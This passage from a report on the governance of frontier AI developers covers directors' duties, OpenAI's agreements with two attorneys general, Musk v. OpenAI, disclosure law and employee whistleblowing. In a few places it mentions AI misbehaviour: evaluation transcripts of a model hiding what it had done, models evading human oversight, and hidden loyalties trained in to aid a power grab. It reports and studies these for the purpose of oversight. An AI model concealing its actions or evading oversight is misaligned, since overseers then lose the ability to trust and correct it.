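One weakness of leaving enforcement to attorneys general is that they are busy. Cindy Lott, Elizabeth Boris and colleagues found in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016) that state charity offices had only about 355 full-time staff in total. Attorneys general are also politicians, and may hesitate to confront a large employer. California's attorney general can share the work by granting a private person relator status, which lets that person sue in the state's name. Elon Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, applied for this status in connection with Musk's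 lawsuit, but the attorney general turned them down in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

### The duty to monitor serious risks

A board can also breach its duties by failing to monitor the company. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, reviewed a settlement at Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this duty in 2006. Directors breach it if they make no real attempt to set up such a system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

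Either failure counts as bad faith, so a company's charter cannot excuse it. But bad faith is hard to prove, and Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

Stockholders had little success suing directors for poor oversight until 2019, when Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, although the company's whole business was ice cream. The 2021 Boeing ruling applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety. Boeing's directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company.

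Safety seems at least as central to an AI developer as it is to an ice-cream maker. A board that never asked about it would be vulnerable to a lawsuit, but OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety committees, and even a timid committee is evidence that the directors tried to oversee safety. A stockholder would therefore have to show that the directors knowingly ignored warnings. OpenAI's directors could hardly deny receiving warnings after the company's security incidents of 2026, but the pauses in training make it difficult to argue that the company ignored them.

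A bigger obstacle is that courts have mostly applied the Caremark duty to companies that broke the law. Hackers used SolarWinds software to break into American government agencies in 2020, and stockholders accused the company's directors of neglecting cybersecurity. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2022. It treated poor cybersecurity as a business risk and found no sign that the directors had acted in bad faith or let the company break the law. Courts would once have viewed the release of a model in breach of a voluntary safety policy in much the same way.

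California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A director who knowingly votes to breach the framework may now be voting to break the law, and Delaware courts treat knowingly breaking the law as disloyal even if it is profitable. This is probably the strongest basis for holding a director personally liable for a safety failure, but no Delaware court is known to have ruled on such a claim against an AI developer.

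### What stockholders can inspect

A stockholder who wants to prove that directors ignored a warning needs to know what the directors saw. Delaware lets any stockholder, even one with a single share, inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing that the stockholder has some credible basis to suspect. Boeing's stockholders obtained more than 600,000 pages this way before filing their complaint.

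Until 2025 the statute did not define "books and records". Judges usually granted access only to formal board papers but could order companies to provide more. In 2019, for example, Delaware's Supreme Court let an investor in Palantir see emails because the company had handled the relevant business informally.

In March 2025, Delaware's legislature defined the company records that a stockholder can inspect. They are mostly formal documents, mainly the charter and bylaws, minutes of meetings, papers that the board or its committees received for their decisions, recent financial statements, and the questionnaires that directors fill in about their independence. The stockholder must describe the purpose of the inspection and the records sought with reasonable precision. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce an equivalent. To see any other record, the stockholder must show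 a compelling need and provide clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential.

This is a serious limitation for AI safety. In the earlier example of the forty transcripts, a stockholder could now probably get the single slide that the directors saw, but not the transcripts or the emails about how to summarise them. If the chief executive approved the release without consulting the board, there might be no slide to request.

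The narrower inspection right still has some value because minutes can also show what a board failed to discuss, which is how Blue Bell's minutes helped its stockholders. The OpenAI Foundation has no stockholders, so no outsider can use this right against it, but an attorney general can investigate a charity and demand its records.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, reviewed OpenAI's restructuring for about a year. In September 2025, after reports that several young ChatGPT users had died, they wrote to the board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it (MLex, 2025). The next month they agreed, with conditions, not to oppose the restructuring.

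The table follows the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's conditions are nearly the same, apart from the promises about California.

| Subject | What OpenAI promised | What California's attorney general learns |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, while it holds its special Class N shares | 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a material cut in these rights |
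| Mission | The company has the same mission as the Foundation and publishes the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles | 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's mission |
| Directors' duties | The Foundation's directors act for its mission, with loyalty and care | No separate notice |
| Foundation's approval | The company needs it to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its main assets, create most new shares that vote on directors, issue more Class N shares, or weaken the rights of existing ones | Notice only if one of the 21-day rules applies |
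| Safety decisions | Directors consider only the mission, and ignore stockholders' returns | No separate notice |
| Safety committee | It stays with the Foundation and has a contractual right to approve the company's safety measures; its chair stays off the company's board but may attend its meetings | The contract, any material amendments, and advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority |
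| Young users | OpenAI keeps taking measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others | No separate notice |
| Resources | The company gives the Foundation reasonable access to staff, research and models without charge, and the Foundation's board settles disagreements | No separate notice |
| Independence | Most of the company's directors are independent, as are all members of its audit, pay and nominating committees; within a year, a second director sits only on the Foundation's board | No separate notice |
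| Conflicts of interest | OpenAI keeps strong conflict policies, and directors who sit on both boards take annual training on their duties | No separate notice |
| Reporting | The company reports publicly on its mission every year | Meetings with Foundation directors twice a year and senior company staff every quarter, with "timely information" |
| California | Both headquarters stay there, subject to the directors' other duties | 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a move |

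The rule on safety decisions is the most important change to the default law. An ordinary PBC's directors must weigh stockholders' returns even when they discuss a dangerous model, but the rule forbids OpenAI's directors to do so. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions on which profit and mission may conflict, such as those about lobbying. The safety committee's exact powers depend on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published when the group wrote.

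One condition had a deadline, and Paul Christiano's appointment about a month before it satisfies Delaware's version, which requires two directors who are not on the company's board. California's version refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, so it is less clear that Christiano counts.

If OpenAI breaks a promise in its agreement with California, the state can take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement contains no fines or automatic penalties, so the attorney general, Rob Bonta, would have to ask a judge for an order. He also reserved all his other rights and could still sue the Foundation's directors under charity law. His decision not to object depended on OpenAI giving him accurate and complete information, so he might be able to reopen the matter if it did not.

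The 21-day notice gives the attorney general time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and go to court, but it gives him no veto. He must also rely heavily on OpenAI for information. The agreement does not require the company to tell him about a particular release or a vote of the safety committee, although he can ask at the regular meetings.

The agreement has no end date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. But its most important promises, which give the Foundation approval rights and the power to appoint directors, last only while the Foundation holds its Class N shares. The Foundation's own board decides whether to give up those shares, though directors who did so for a bad reason would risk a lawsuit for breach of duty.

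Critics disagree about how much the conditions achieve. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Not For Private Gain says oversight may become more active, since officials now have regular meetings and can check specific promises. But they have less to oversee because the nonprofit gave up direct management of the business.

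Obsolete's *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* describes the outcome as political. Attorneys general are elected, and OpenAI executives had reportedly suggested that the company might leave California, though Altman said he had promised Bonta not to make that threat. The officials won real concessions, including the rule on safety decisions, but their bargaining position was strongest while OpenAI needed their consent. To enforce the agreement now, they would have to sue one of the state's most valuable companies.

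### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk's lawsuit tested whether a private person could enforce OpenAI's mission instead. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He sued in state court in February 2024 and in federal court that August.

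A donor normally loses control of a gift and has no more right than a stranger to supervise the charity. Musk argued that OpenAI had accepted his money on particular terms, which created a charitable trust that he could enforce. In May 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed some of his claims, including breach of fiduciary duty, but let others continue. Obsolete reported that she had said she could block the restructuring if Musk had standing (the right to bring the claim). In January 2026, she refused to decide the case for OpenAI without a trial, and Law360 reported that his fraud allegations would go to trial too.

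The judge split the trial into a liability phase and, if needed, a later remedies phase, and gave the jury only an advisory role, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. Musk wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's charity and Altman to lose his board seat.

On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the finding disposed of both claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jurors so did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped with a breach, or whether Musk had behaved too badly to deserve a remedy. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims as untimely under a three-year limit.

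Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal later that month, according to Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, though the judge had suggested it would be difficult. The case also includes antitrust claims that the jury did not consider. MLex (2026) reported on July 1 that the judge had appointed another federal judge to mediate those claims, along with any others without a final judgment. No appeals court is known to have ruled by early December.

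The legal question of whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose therefore remains open. The case did show that a large donor can get such a claim to trial. But few donors could pay for a case like this, and Musk owned a competitor, which gave him a reason to sue unrelated to the mission. The time limit is also a problem when a charity changes gradually, because a donor who waits for clear proof may miss it. California's attorney general usually has ten years to sue over a charitable trust.

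### A release against the company's own policy

Suppose a company's published policy forbids releasing any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until outside testers approve the model's safeguards. The testers report that the safeguards fail. The board votes to release the model anyway because a competitor is about to launch a similar one, and records that the danger will soon exist whatever the board does.

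If the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee had agreed to this, either attorney general could sue. Their case would be strong if emails showed that the committee wanted to protect sales, since its members are allowed to consider only the mission. It would be much weaker if the members sincerely believed that OpenAI had to stay at the front of the field to make AI safer. The attorneys general might not learn of the vote until a quarterly meeting, after people had been using the model for weeks.

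Stockholders could sue the directors of a PBC. When OpenAI restructured, its Foundation and Microsoft each held far more than the 2% of stock required to sue, but most of the Foundation's directors would be suing themselves, and Microsoft profits from OpenAI's products. At Anthropic, anyone with $2 million of stock could challenge how the directors had balanced the different interests. The directors would reply that they had read the testers' report and weighed it against the competitor's plans. A court might well accept this, and the directors' own shares would not by themselves count as a conflict of interest.

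Anthropic's trustees would usually have had no vote on the decision, but this board came close to making the argument about rivals' systems that requires their approval. If they approved, Anthropic or a qualifying group of stockholders could accuse them of neglecting the trust's purpose. If Anthropic did so, it would be objecting to a decision that its own board had also made.

At Alphabet, a stockholder with a single share could bring a derivative suit. But if the release made money, the company would have no loss for the directors to repay. The stockholder would do better to argue that the board knowingly broke California's law, and would have a much stronger case after a disaster, when the company faced fines and claims from victims.

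California's attorney general could also seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of the frontier AI law, whatever the company's legal form. The board could have avoided much of this legal risk by changing the policy before it voted, because the law allows a developer to change its policy if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Do broad duties leave directors unaccountable?

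The hypothetical directors could defend themselves by pointing to profit, safety or competition, depending on who sued. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued more generally in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991) that a manager who must serve both investors and the community is "answerable to neither". If a director fails one group, she can say she was serving the other.

Some evidence suggests that directors do not use such freedom for the public. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita studied more than a hundred private-equity buyouts in states whose laws let directors consider employees, customers and communities when selling a company. The directors negotiated higher prices for stockholders and often benefits for executives, but obtained very little for anyone else. These companies had no mission, so directors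 who joined a board because of its mission might behave better.

One argument against stricter duties is that directors need discretion to put safety first. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a measure that Craigslist's founders had adopted to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority stockholder. The judge held that the founders of a for-profit company could not defend the measure by saying they wanted to put something other than stockholders' value first. Under the same rule, an AI developer could still justify many pauses as good for its business in the long run, but it would struggle to justify one that it admitted had no business benefit. Stricter duties could also weaken safety if only stockholders can enforce them, since stockholders are more likely to sue over a costly delay than over a profitable release.

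This is a good argument for letting directors give up profit, but it doesn't justify giving them the same freedom to endanger other people. A court could defer to a board that delays a model and examine more closely one that overrules its own safety tests. OpenAI's rule on safety decisions only partly solves this problem, because directors can no longer use profit to justify a release but can still say that almost any release serves the mission.

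Not For Private Gain calls on the attorneys general to require a written record, made at the time, of how the safety committee reached each important decision. The committee would keep its discretion, and the attorneys general would have better evidence of whether it had considered only the mission.

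## What these companies must disclose about their governance

People can't challenge a board's decision unless they know about it. American and European law requires AI developers to disclose much about who governs them, but lawmakers wrote most of these rules to help investors, tax inspectors or emergency planners. The duties also vary between companies. Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and now Anthropic are listed, so they must report to the public regularly, while OpenAI has no such duty.

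| Source of the duty | Who files | What it covers | When, and to whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | Companies selling shares to the public | Voting power, directors, risks, main contracts | Before the sale, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes it | Investors can sue over false statements; SEC fines |
| Annual report and proxy statement | Listed companies | Directors, committees, pay, dealings with insiders | Yearly, to the SEC, which publishes them | The same |
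| Form 8-K | Listed companies | Departures of directors and top executives, among other events | Within four business days, to the SEC, which publishes it | The same |
| Form 990 | Charities, including the OpenAI Foundation | Directors, pay, governance policies | Yearly, to the tax authority; the public can get a copy | Daily fines up to a low cap; loss of tax exemption after three missed years |
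| Delaware benefit statement | PBCs | How the company pursued its public purpose | At least every two years, to stockholders | None specified |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, risk summaries, serious incidents | Partly to the public, partly to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same companies | Much the same | From January 2027, to the public and the state's Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
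| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable models sold in the EU | Safety framework, a report on each model, who is responsible for risk | Mostly by the model's launch, to the European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What listed companies tell investors

Before its annual meeting, a listed company sends shareholders a proxy statement, which must name the directors, identify the independent ones, describe the committees, disclose large dealings with insiders and describe the board's role in overseeing risk. A few general paragraphs on risk oversight are usually enough. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026), and its first annual report is due by the end of March 2027. Until now, the company has accounted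 for itself in blog posts and research reports on a schedule it chose (Vonk, *Anthropic goes public*, 2026).

The disclosure rule most useful for safety covers directors who resign. A listed company must announce a director's resignation within four business days. If the director left because of a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive knows this, the company must describe the disagreement. It must also publish any letter the director wrote about it, and give the director a chance to correct the company's account.

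Jay Kreps left Anthropic's board in May 2026, before the listing, so these disclosure rules did not apply and loops could only presume that he had a conflict of interest. If Kreps had left over a safety dispute after the listing, Anthropic would have had to disclose the dispute within days. The same rule would have covered Toner, McCauley and Sutskever if OpenAI had been listed in 2023. But it would not have forced the board to explain why it dismissed Altman as chief executive, because a company need not give reasons for dismissing an executive.

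The rule covers directors but not trustees, so Anthropic would not have to file a notice under it if one of its trustees resigned because the others would not confront the founders. This is a significant gap, because the trustees choose most of the board and are best placed to notice that the arrangement is failing.

Securities law is much stricter about executives' share dealings than about board decisions on model safety. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, reported in *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026) that he sold 830,000 shares on November 27 for about $75 million. Executives must report such a sale within two business days. No equivalent rule requires a company to report that its board voted to release a model against the advice of its safety staff.

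Investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Omissions are harder to sue over. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in a case about the infrastructure company Macquarie, that leaving something out breaks the main antifraud rule only if it makes the company's other statements misleading. A company that never describes how it handles safety objections therefore faces less legal risk than one that describes its process and then departs from it.

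### Charities and benefit corporations

The OpenAI Foundation has no investors, but as a charity it must file an annual return, Form 990. In it, the foundation must list its directors and their pay, state how many are independent, and say whether it has a conflict-of-interest policy. It must also say whether the board kept minutes at the time of its meetings, but it doesn't have to disclose what the minutes contain.

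These returns can still reveal changes in a charity's stated mission. OpenAI's return for 2023 described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", and the return for 2024 left out the word "safely". But the return for 2026 isn't due until May 2027, or November with an extension, so the public may wait 22 months to read about something that happened in January 2026. A large charity that files late pays a little over $100 a day, up to a maximum in the tens of thousands of dollars, which is trivial for the OpenAI Foundation.

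Delaware requires PBCs to give their stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how they have served their purpose, but they do not have to publish it or let anyone outside check it. Nevada requires its benefit corporations to file annual reports, but they may leave out directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information. xAI stopped being a Nevada benefit corporation in May 2024, but the press coverage of the change that the Future of Life Institute cites dates from August 2025. For about 15 months, the public had no easy way of knowing that the company had given up its legal commitment to a public benefit.

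Anthropic discloses more than Delaware requires. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it plans to repeat every year, assesses the company's progress on five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The trustees wrote a closing commentary of about two pages. But the company chose the goals and graded itself on them, and Delaware law would let it drop the report next year. OpenAI has less freedom to stop reporting, because it promised California's attorney general that it would report publicly on its mission every year.

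### The new AI laws

California's SB 53 is the first American law to make the largest AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. Their published safety framework must include the "internal governance practices" that ensure they follow it. The law does not mention the board, so a company could comply by describing a committee of managers.

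When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, including how much outside evaluators were involved. It must report serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether it follows its framework. It can redact trade secrets and details that could threaten security, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

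New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, which it did in 2026. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, much less time than California allows. They will also have to file a statement of who owns them. Few other AI laws require developers to disclose anything directly about control. The statement could be informative for a private company like OpenAI, but a list of major owners would not show who controls it, because the OpenAI Foundation's control does not depend on the shares it holds.

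In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI rules. But a court could still strike down the state laws, or Congress could pass a new law overriding them.

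The EU has the most extensive provisions on boards. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Companies that sign it must assign oversight of systemic risk to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body. They must also decide which executives manage the risk, who advises them and who independently checks that the process works, and give all of these people enough staff, money and information.

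OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the AI Act binds both companies. For each model, signatories send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable and how they decided to go ahead with it. They publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the officials who read the full reports must keep them confidential.

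The EU's maximum penalty is far larger than California's. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so it took in the equivalent of California's maximum fine for one violation roughly every eight minutes. The EU's maximum, based on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, would be about $1 billion. California's law may still influence a company that can easily afford the fine, because customers and shareholders' lawyers would take an interest in a finding that the company lied about safety.

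### Anthropic before and after its listing

In 2023, Anthropic announced its trust but kept the trust agreement private for the next three years. Outsiders relied on Anthropic's description and on a summary by the lawyers who had helped design the trust. They could also obtain the company's charter, because Delaware provides copies of charters. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman ordered several versions and shared them online. Willison (2026) used them to trace a change in the company's stated purpose, from the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in 2021 to the long-term benefit of humanity in later versions.

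The charter did not answer the most important questions. In early October 2026, loops could not tell how stockholders might dissolve the trust, whether there were unpublished rules for choosing trustees, or whether a separate voting agreement obliged the trust to appoint particular directors. Anthropic's announcement that Chris Liddell, a sitting director, had been appointed did not mention the trust, so loops worked out by elimination that the trust must have appointed him.

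The secrecy made the trust hard to judge. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had suggested it might be too weak. On October 22, while Anthropic was already courting investors, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and able to block important decisions. The prospectus, filed four days later, supports a narrower description of the trust's power because, as Popular AI explained, the trustees work mainly through the directors they choose.

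The public first learned of the special voting power of Anthropic's founders through a leak. The SEC lets companies submit draft prospectuses confidentially, but in late September Reuters reported from a copy it had seen that the founders would hold 50.1% of the vote. Ya Libnan reprinted the story as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Anthropic published the prospectus on October 26, which gave the public 24 days to study the arrangement before trading began.

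Rijo reported that the prospectus came with 33 exhibits, including the trust's and the founders' agreements. Readers could now see how the five classes of stock fit together, when the founders' power would lapse, and which exemption from Nasdaq's rules Anthropic was using. They also learned of a fallback that, according to KSL, would require directors to follow the provisions about Anthropic's public purpose even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the trust's special stock. Anthropic calls the structure "novel" on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and refers buyers to a section on its risks.

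Much remains private. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts under a rule that lets companies omit terms that are confidential and not material to investors. The omissions include the revenue targets on which some of Google's funding depends. A board that delays a model for safety reasons might miss a target and lose the money, and outsiders cannot calculate how strong that pressure is. The public also has no minutes from the board or the trust, and no official explanation of why the trustees left a board seat empty for months.

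Anthropic had to publish the trust agreement because it wanted to sell shares. If it had stayed private, it could have kept the agreement secret indefinitely, even though the public is supposed to be the trust's main beneficiary. loops had asked Anthropic to publish the agreement without waiting for the listing. Publication does not seem to have harmed the company, though a few weeks is a short trial, and it is hard to see what three years of secrecy protected. The Oversight Board (2023), which Meta set up to review decisions about content on its platforms, posts its trust agreement and an amendment on its website.

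### Could an outsider learn that a board overrode a safety objection?

Suppose a company's head of safety objects on March 1 to releasing a new model, because testers found that it helps novices break into computer networks. The board hears the objection on March 3 and votes to go ahead. The company releases the model on March 10, and nobody resigns.

California's law requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessment on March 10. The summary might include the test result, but it does not have to include the head of safety's objection or the board's vote. If the company's framework gives the head of safety a veto, the company has broken the law by ignoring it, but California's attorney general would need to find out before seeking a fine. If the framework gives the board the final decision, the company has followed its own rules.

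The AI Office in Brussels would probably receive the best information. If the company has signed the code and sells the model in Europe, its report should describe how it decided to proceed, and officials can ask for more. They might learn about the dispute within days or weeks, but they could not tell the public. If the company were OpenAI, California's attorney general could also ask about the release at a quarterly meeting.

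The company would have to tell investors about a board decision only if omitting it made one of the company's other statements misleading. A stockholder could inspect the board's minutes, but would first need a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing. The OpenAI Foundation's annual tax filing, Form 990, would confirm a year or more later that its board keeps minutes, but would not have to include them.

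If a director resigned on March 4 over the vote, however, a listed company would have to announce the resignation and describe the disagreement within four business days, possibly before the release. The public would learn that a director considered the decision serious enough to leave over, and roughly why. But the director would lose their vote on every later decision, so one who expects more disputes may reasonably prefer to stay and keep quiet.

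An outsider therefore probably could not learn of the override from required public filings unless someone resigned. The news would have to come from an employee, a leak or a lawsuit, as most details of OpenAI's 2023 crisis did.

Legislators could close this gap by extending the rule on resignations. A developer would have to announce within four business days that its board had overruled a named safety officer or committee, but would not have to publish the discussion. The main objection is that executives might avoid the rule by pressing the head of safety to call an objection a "concern", or by settling the matter before it reached the board. The rule would work best where the safety body must formally approve or reject each release, because a missing approval is harder to hide than an objection that has been toned down.

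### Models that only insiders know about

Most disclosure about AI models begins when a company releases them. Before that, employees may use a model for months to write code, run experiments or look for security flaws. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued that this internal use should have its own oversight. A company's most capable systems may be the ones it uses to build their successors, and users, journalists and outside researchers cannot find faults in a model they cannot use.

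*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, connects this secrecy to the small number of people in charge. Anyone trying to seize power illegitimately has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a few executives who controlled the best models might need hardly anyone else. They could also train hidden loyalties into systems that other institutions later rely on. Others could respond only if they knew that the capability existed and who could direct it.

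The argument depends on a large gap between what a company has and what outsiders know it has. Commercial pressure usually keeps the gap small, since a company earns nothing from customers on an unreleased model. But Anthropic's founders say they may move more slowly for safety. Their example, according to Vonk, is a model they held back from wide release because of its abilities in cyberattack and defence. Such caution protects the public from misuse, but it also means that only insiders and a few chosen partners have the model for longer. Anthropic told the public it was holding the model back, but a less open company could have kept quiet.

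This gap in disclosure would also matter more if AI progress sped up. On November 2, Anthropic added a sentence to its prospectus saying that internal estimates suggested it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This forecast is of obvious importance to the public, and it appeared as a warning to investors about risks to the business. OpenAI, which has no prospectus, might reach the same conclusion about its own models without having to tell investors at large.

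California's law requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of these risks. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model passes a threshold of computing power, even if the model is still in training. But the Act mostly concerns models that a company intends to put on the European market.

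Companies have two serious reasons for not saying more. If a developer announces that it has a model that can break into most networks, foreign intelligence services learn what to steal and from whom. Rivals also learn that such a model is possible, which can save them a great deal of money and may prompt them to hurry. A disclosure rule meant to reduce danger could therefore speed up the race between developers.

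These objections are strong against publishing details of capabilities but much weaker against publishing governance rules. A company could disclose which body must approve the internal use of a new model, whether that body includes anyone from outside management, and whom the company tells when a model crosses a danger threshold. A spy or competitor would gain very little from this. The company could also disclose how many people have access to the model, but their names are more sensitive because they could become targets for bribery or blackmail.

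Companies could disclose the details of their systems' capabilities to officials in confidence, roughly as California and the EU have chosen. How well this works depends on the officials. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly prepares for fires, floods and earthquakes, and may struggle to judge whether a summary leaves out something important. A more expert agency might be closer to the armed forces, and a government that learns of a secret capability may want to use it rather than restrain it. Sending the same report to two agencies with different interests would reduce this danger but slightly raise the risk of leaks.

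### DeepMind's ethics board

Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought the British AI company DeepMind in January 2014. Google and DeepMind never published the names of the board's members, its rules or its decisions, although journalists kept asking.

In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* that, before the sale, DeepMind's founders and Google had signed an agreement giving the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created. But Parmy Olson wrote in *Supremacy* (2024) that the board met once, at SpaceX's offices in 2015, and that Google did not continue with it. Olson had also reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure before Google ended the talks.

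For years, outsiders could not tell whether DeepMind's board was the most important safeguard in AI or had stopped meeting. They did not even know whether it had any members. This was worse than the uncertainty about Anthropic's trust. Anthropic named its trustees and described their main powers from the start, so critics could at least notice a vacancy.

Today's rules would only partly prevent this from happening again. Alphabet does not have to describe a subsidiary's internal committee in its SEC filings unless the committee matters to investors. California's law would require Google to mention such a board if the company used it to help ensure compliance with its safety framework. Under the EU's code, the AI Office would learn of the board if Google relied on it to oversee systemic risk. An ethics board that existed mainly to reassure the public might fall outside all of these rules,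 because they do not require a company to disclose a safeguard that it does not use.

### Independent ratings

Several organisations compare what companies disclose, and the best known comparison that considers governance is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The institute's staff collect evidence on each company from public documents and a questionnaire, and independent experts use it to grade the companies. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts considered 35 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI received an overall C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D and Alibaba a D-.

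These grades combine governance with matters such as safety research and the current harms of a company's products, so a company could improve its grade without changing its board. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, though it leaves the grading to outside experts. More fundamentally, the experts can assess only what they are shown. The index's entry on Anthropic's structure relied on the company's own announcements to describe the trustees' independence and the stockholders' "failsafe", because the trust agreement was still private. Its entries on Meta and Google DeepMind identified them in a few words as for-profit companies or parts of one, although the founders' votes at both parent companies were on the public record.

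Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index uses a stricter method. Researchers count how many of 100 yes-or-no indicators a company satisfies, such as whether it discloses the sources of its training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers revised the indicators and included different companies. The index mostly measures openness about models and their effects, not about who governs the companies or how their boards vote.

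Neither index measures whether a board has ever used its powers. A rating could at least record whether a company publishes the documents that give its controlling group its powers, whether it announces and explains departures from that group, and whether it reports how often its safety body has objected to a release. Anthropic would now score well on the first. The OpenAI Foundation would lose marks if it still has not published the board resolution that defines its safety committee's powers.

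## How employees can inform, warn and vote

Outsiders would probably not learn that a board had overruled its head of safety unless an employee disclosed it. Employees often know about a problem long before a regulator does, and sometimes before their own directors. They can tell the board in confidence, tell the authorities, or act together to pressure the company. At Anthropic they can also vote on a few questions.

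### From an engineer to the boardroom

California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, also gives staff a way to raise concerns with the board. For example, one of the evaluators who found forty cases of a model hiding what it had done might use it if she thought her manager's one-page summary played them down.

Her company must run an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, "covered employees" can use it to report a catastrophic risk. They are the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator almost certainly qualifies. Someone who guards the company's servers might, depending on how courts read the definition, and someone in marketing would not. Any employee can most likely use the channel to report that the company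 has broken SB 53.

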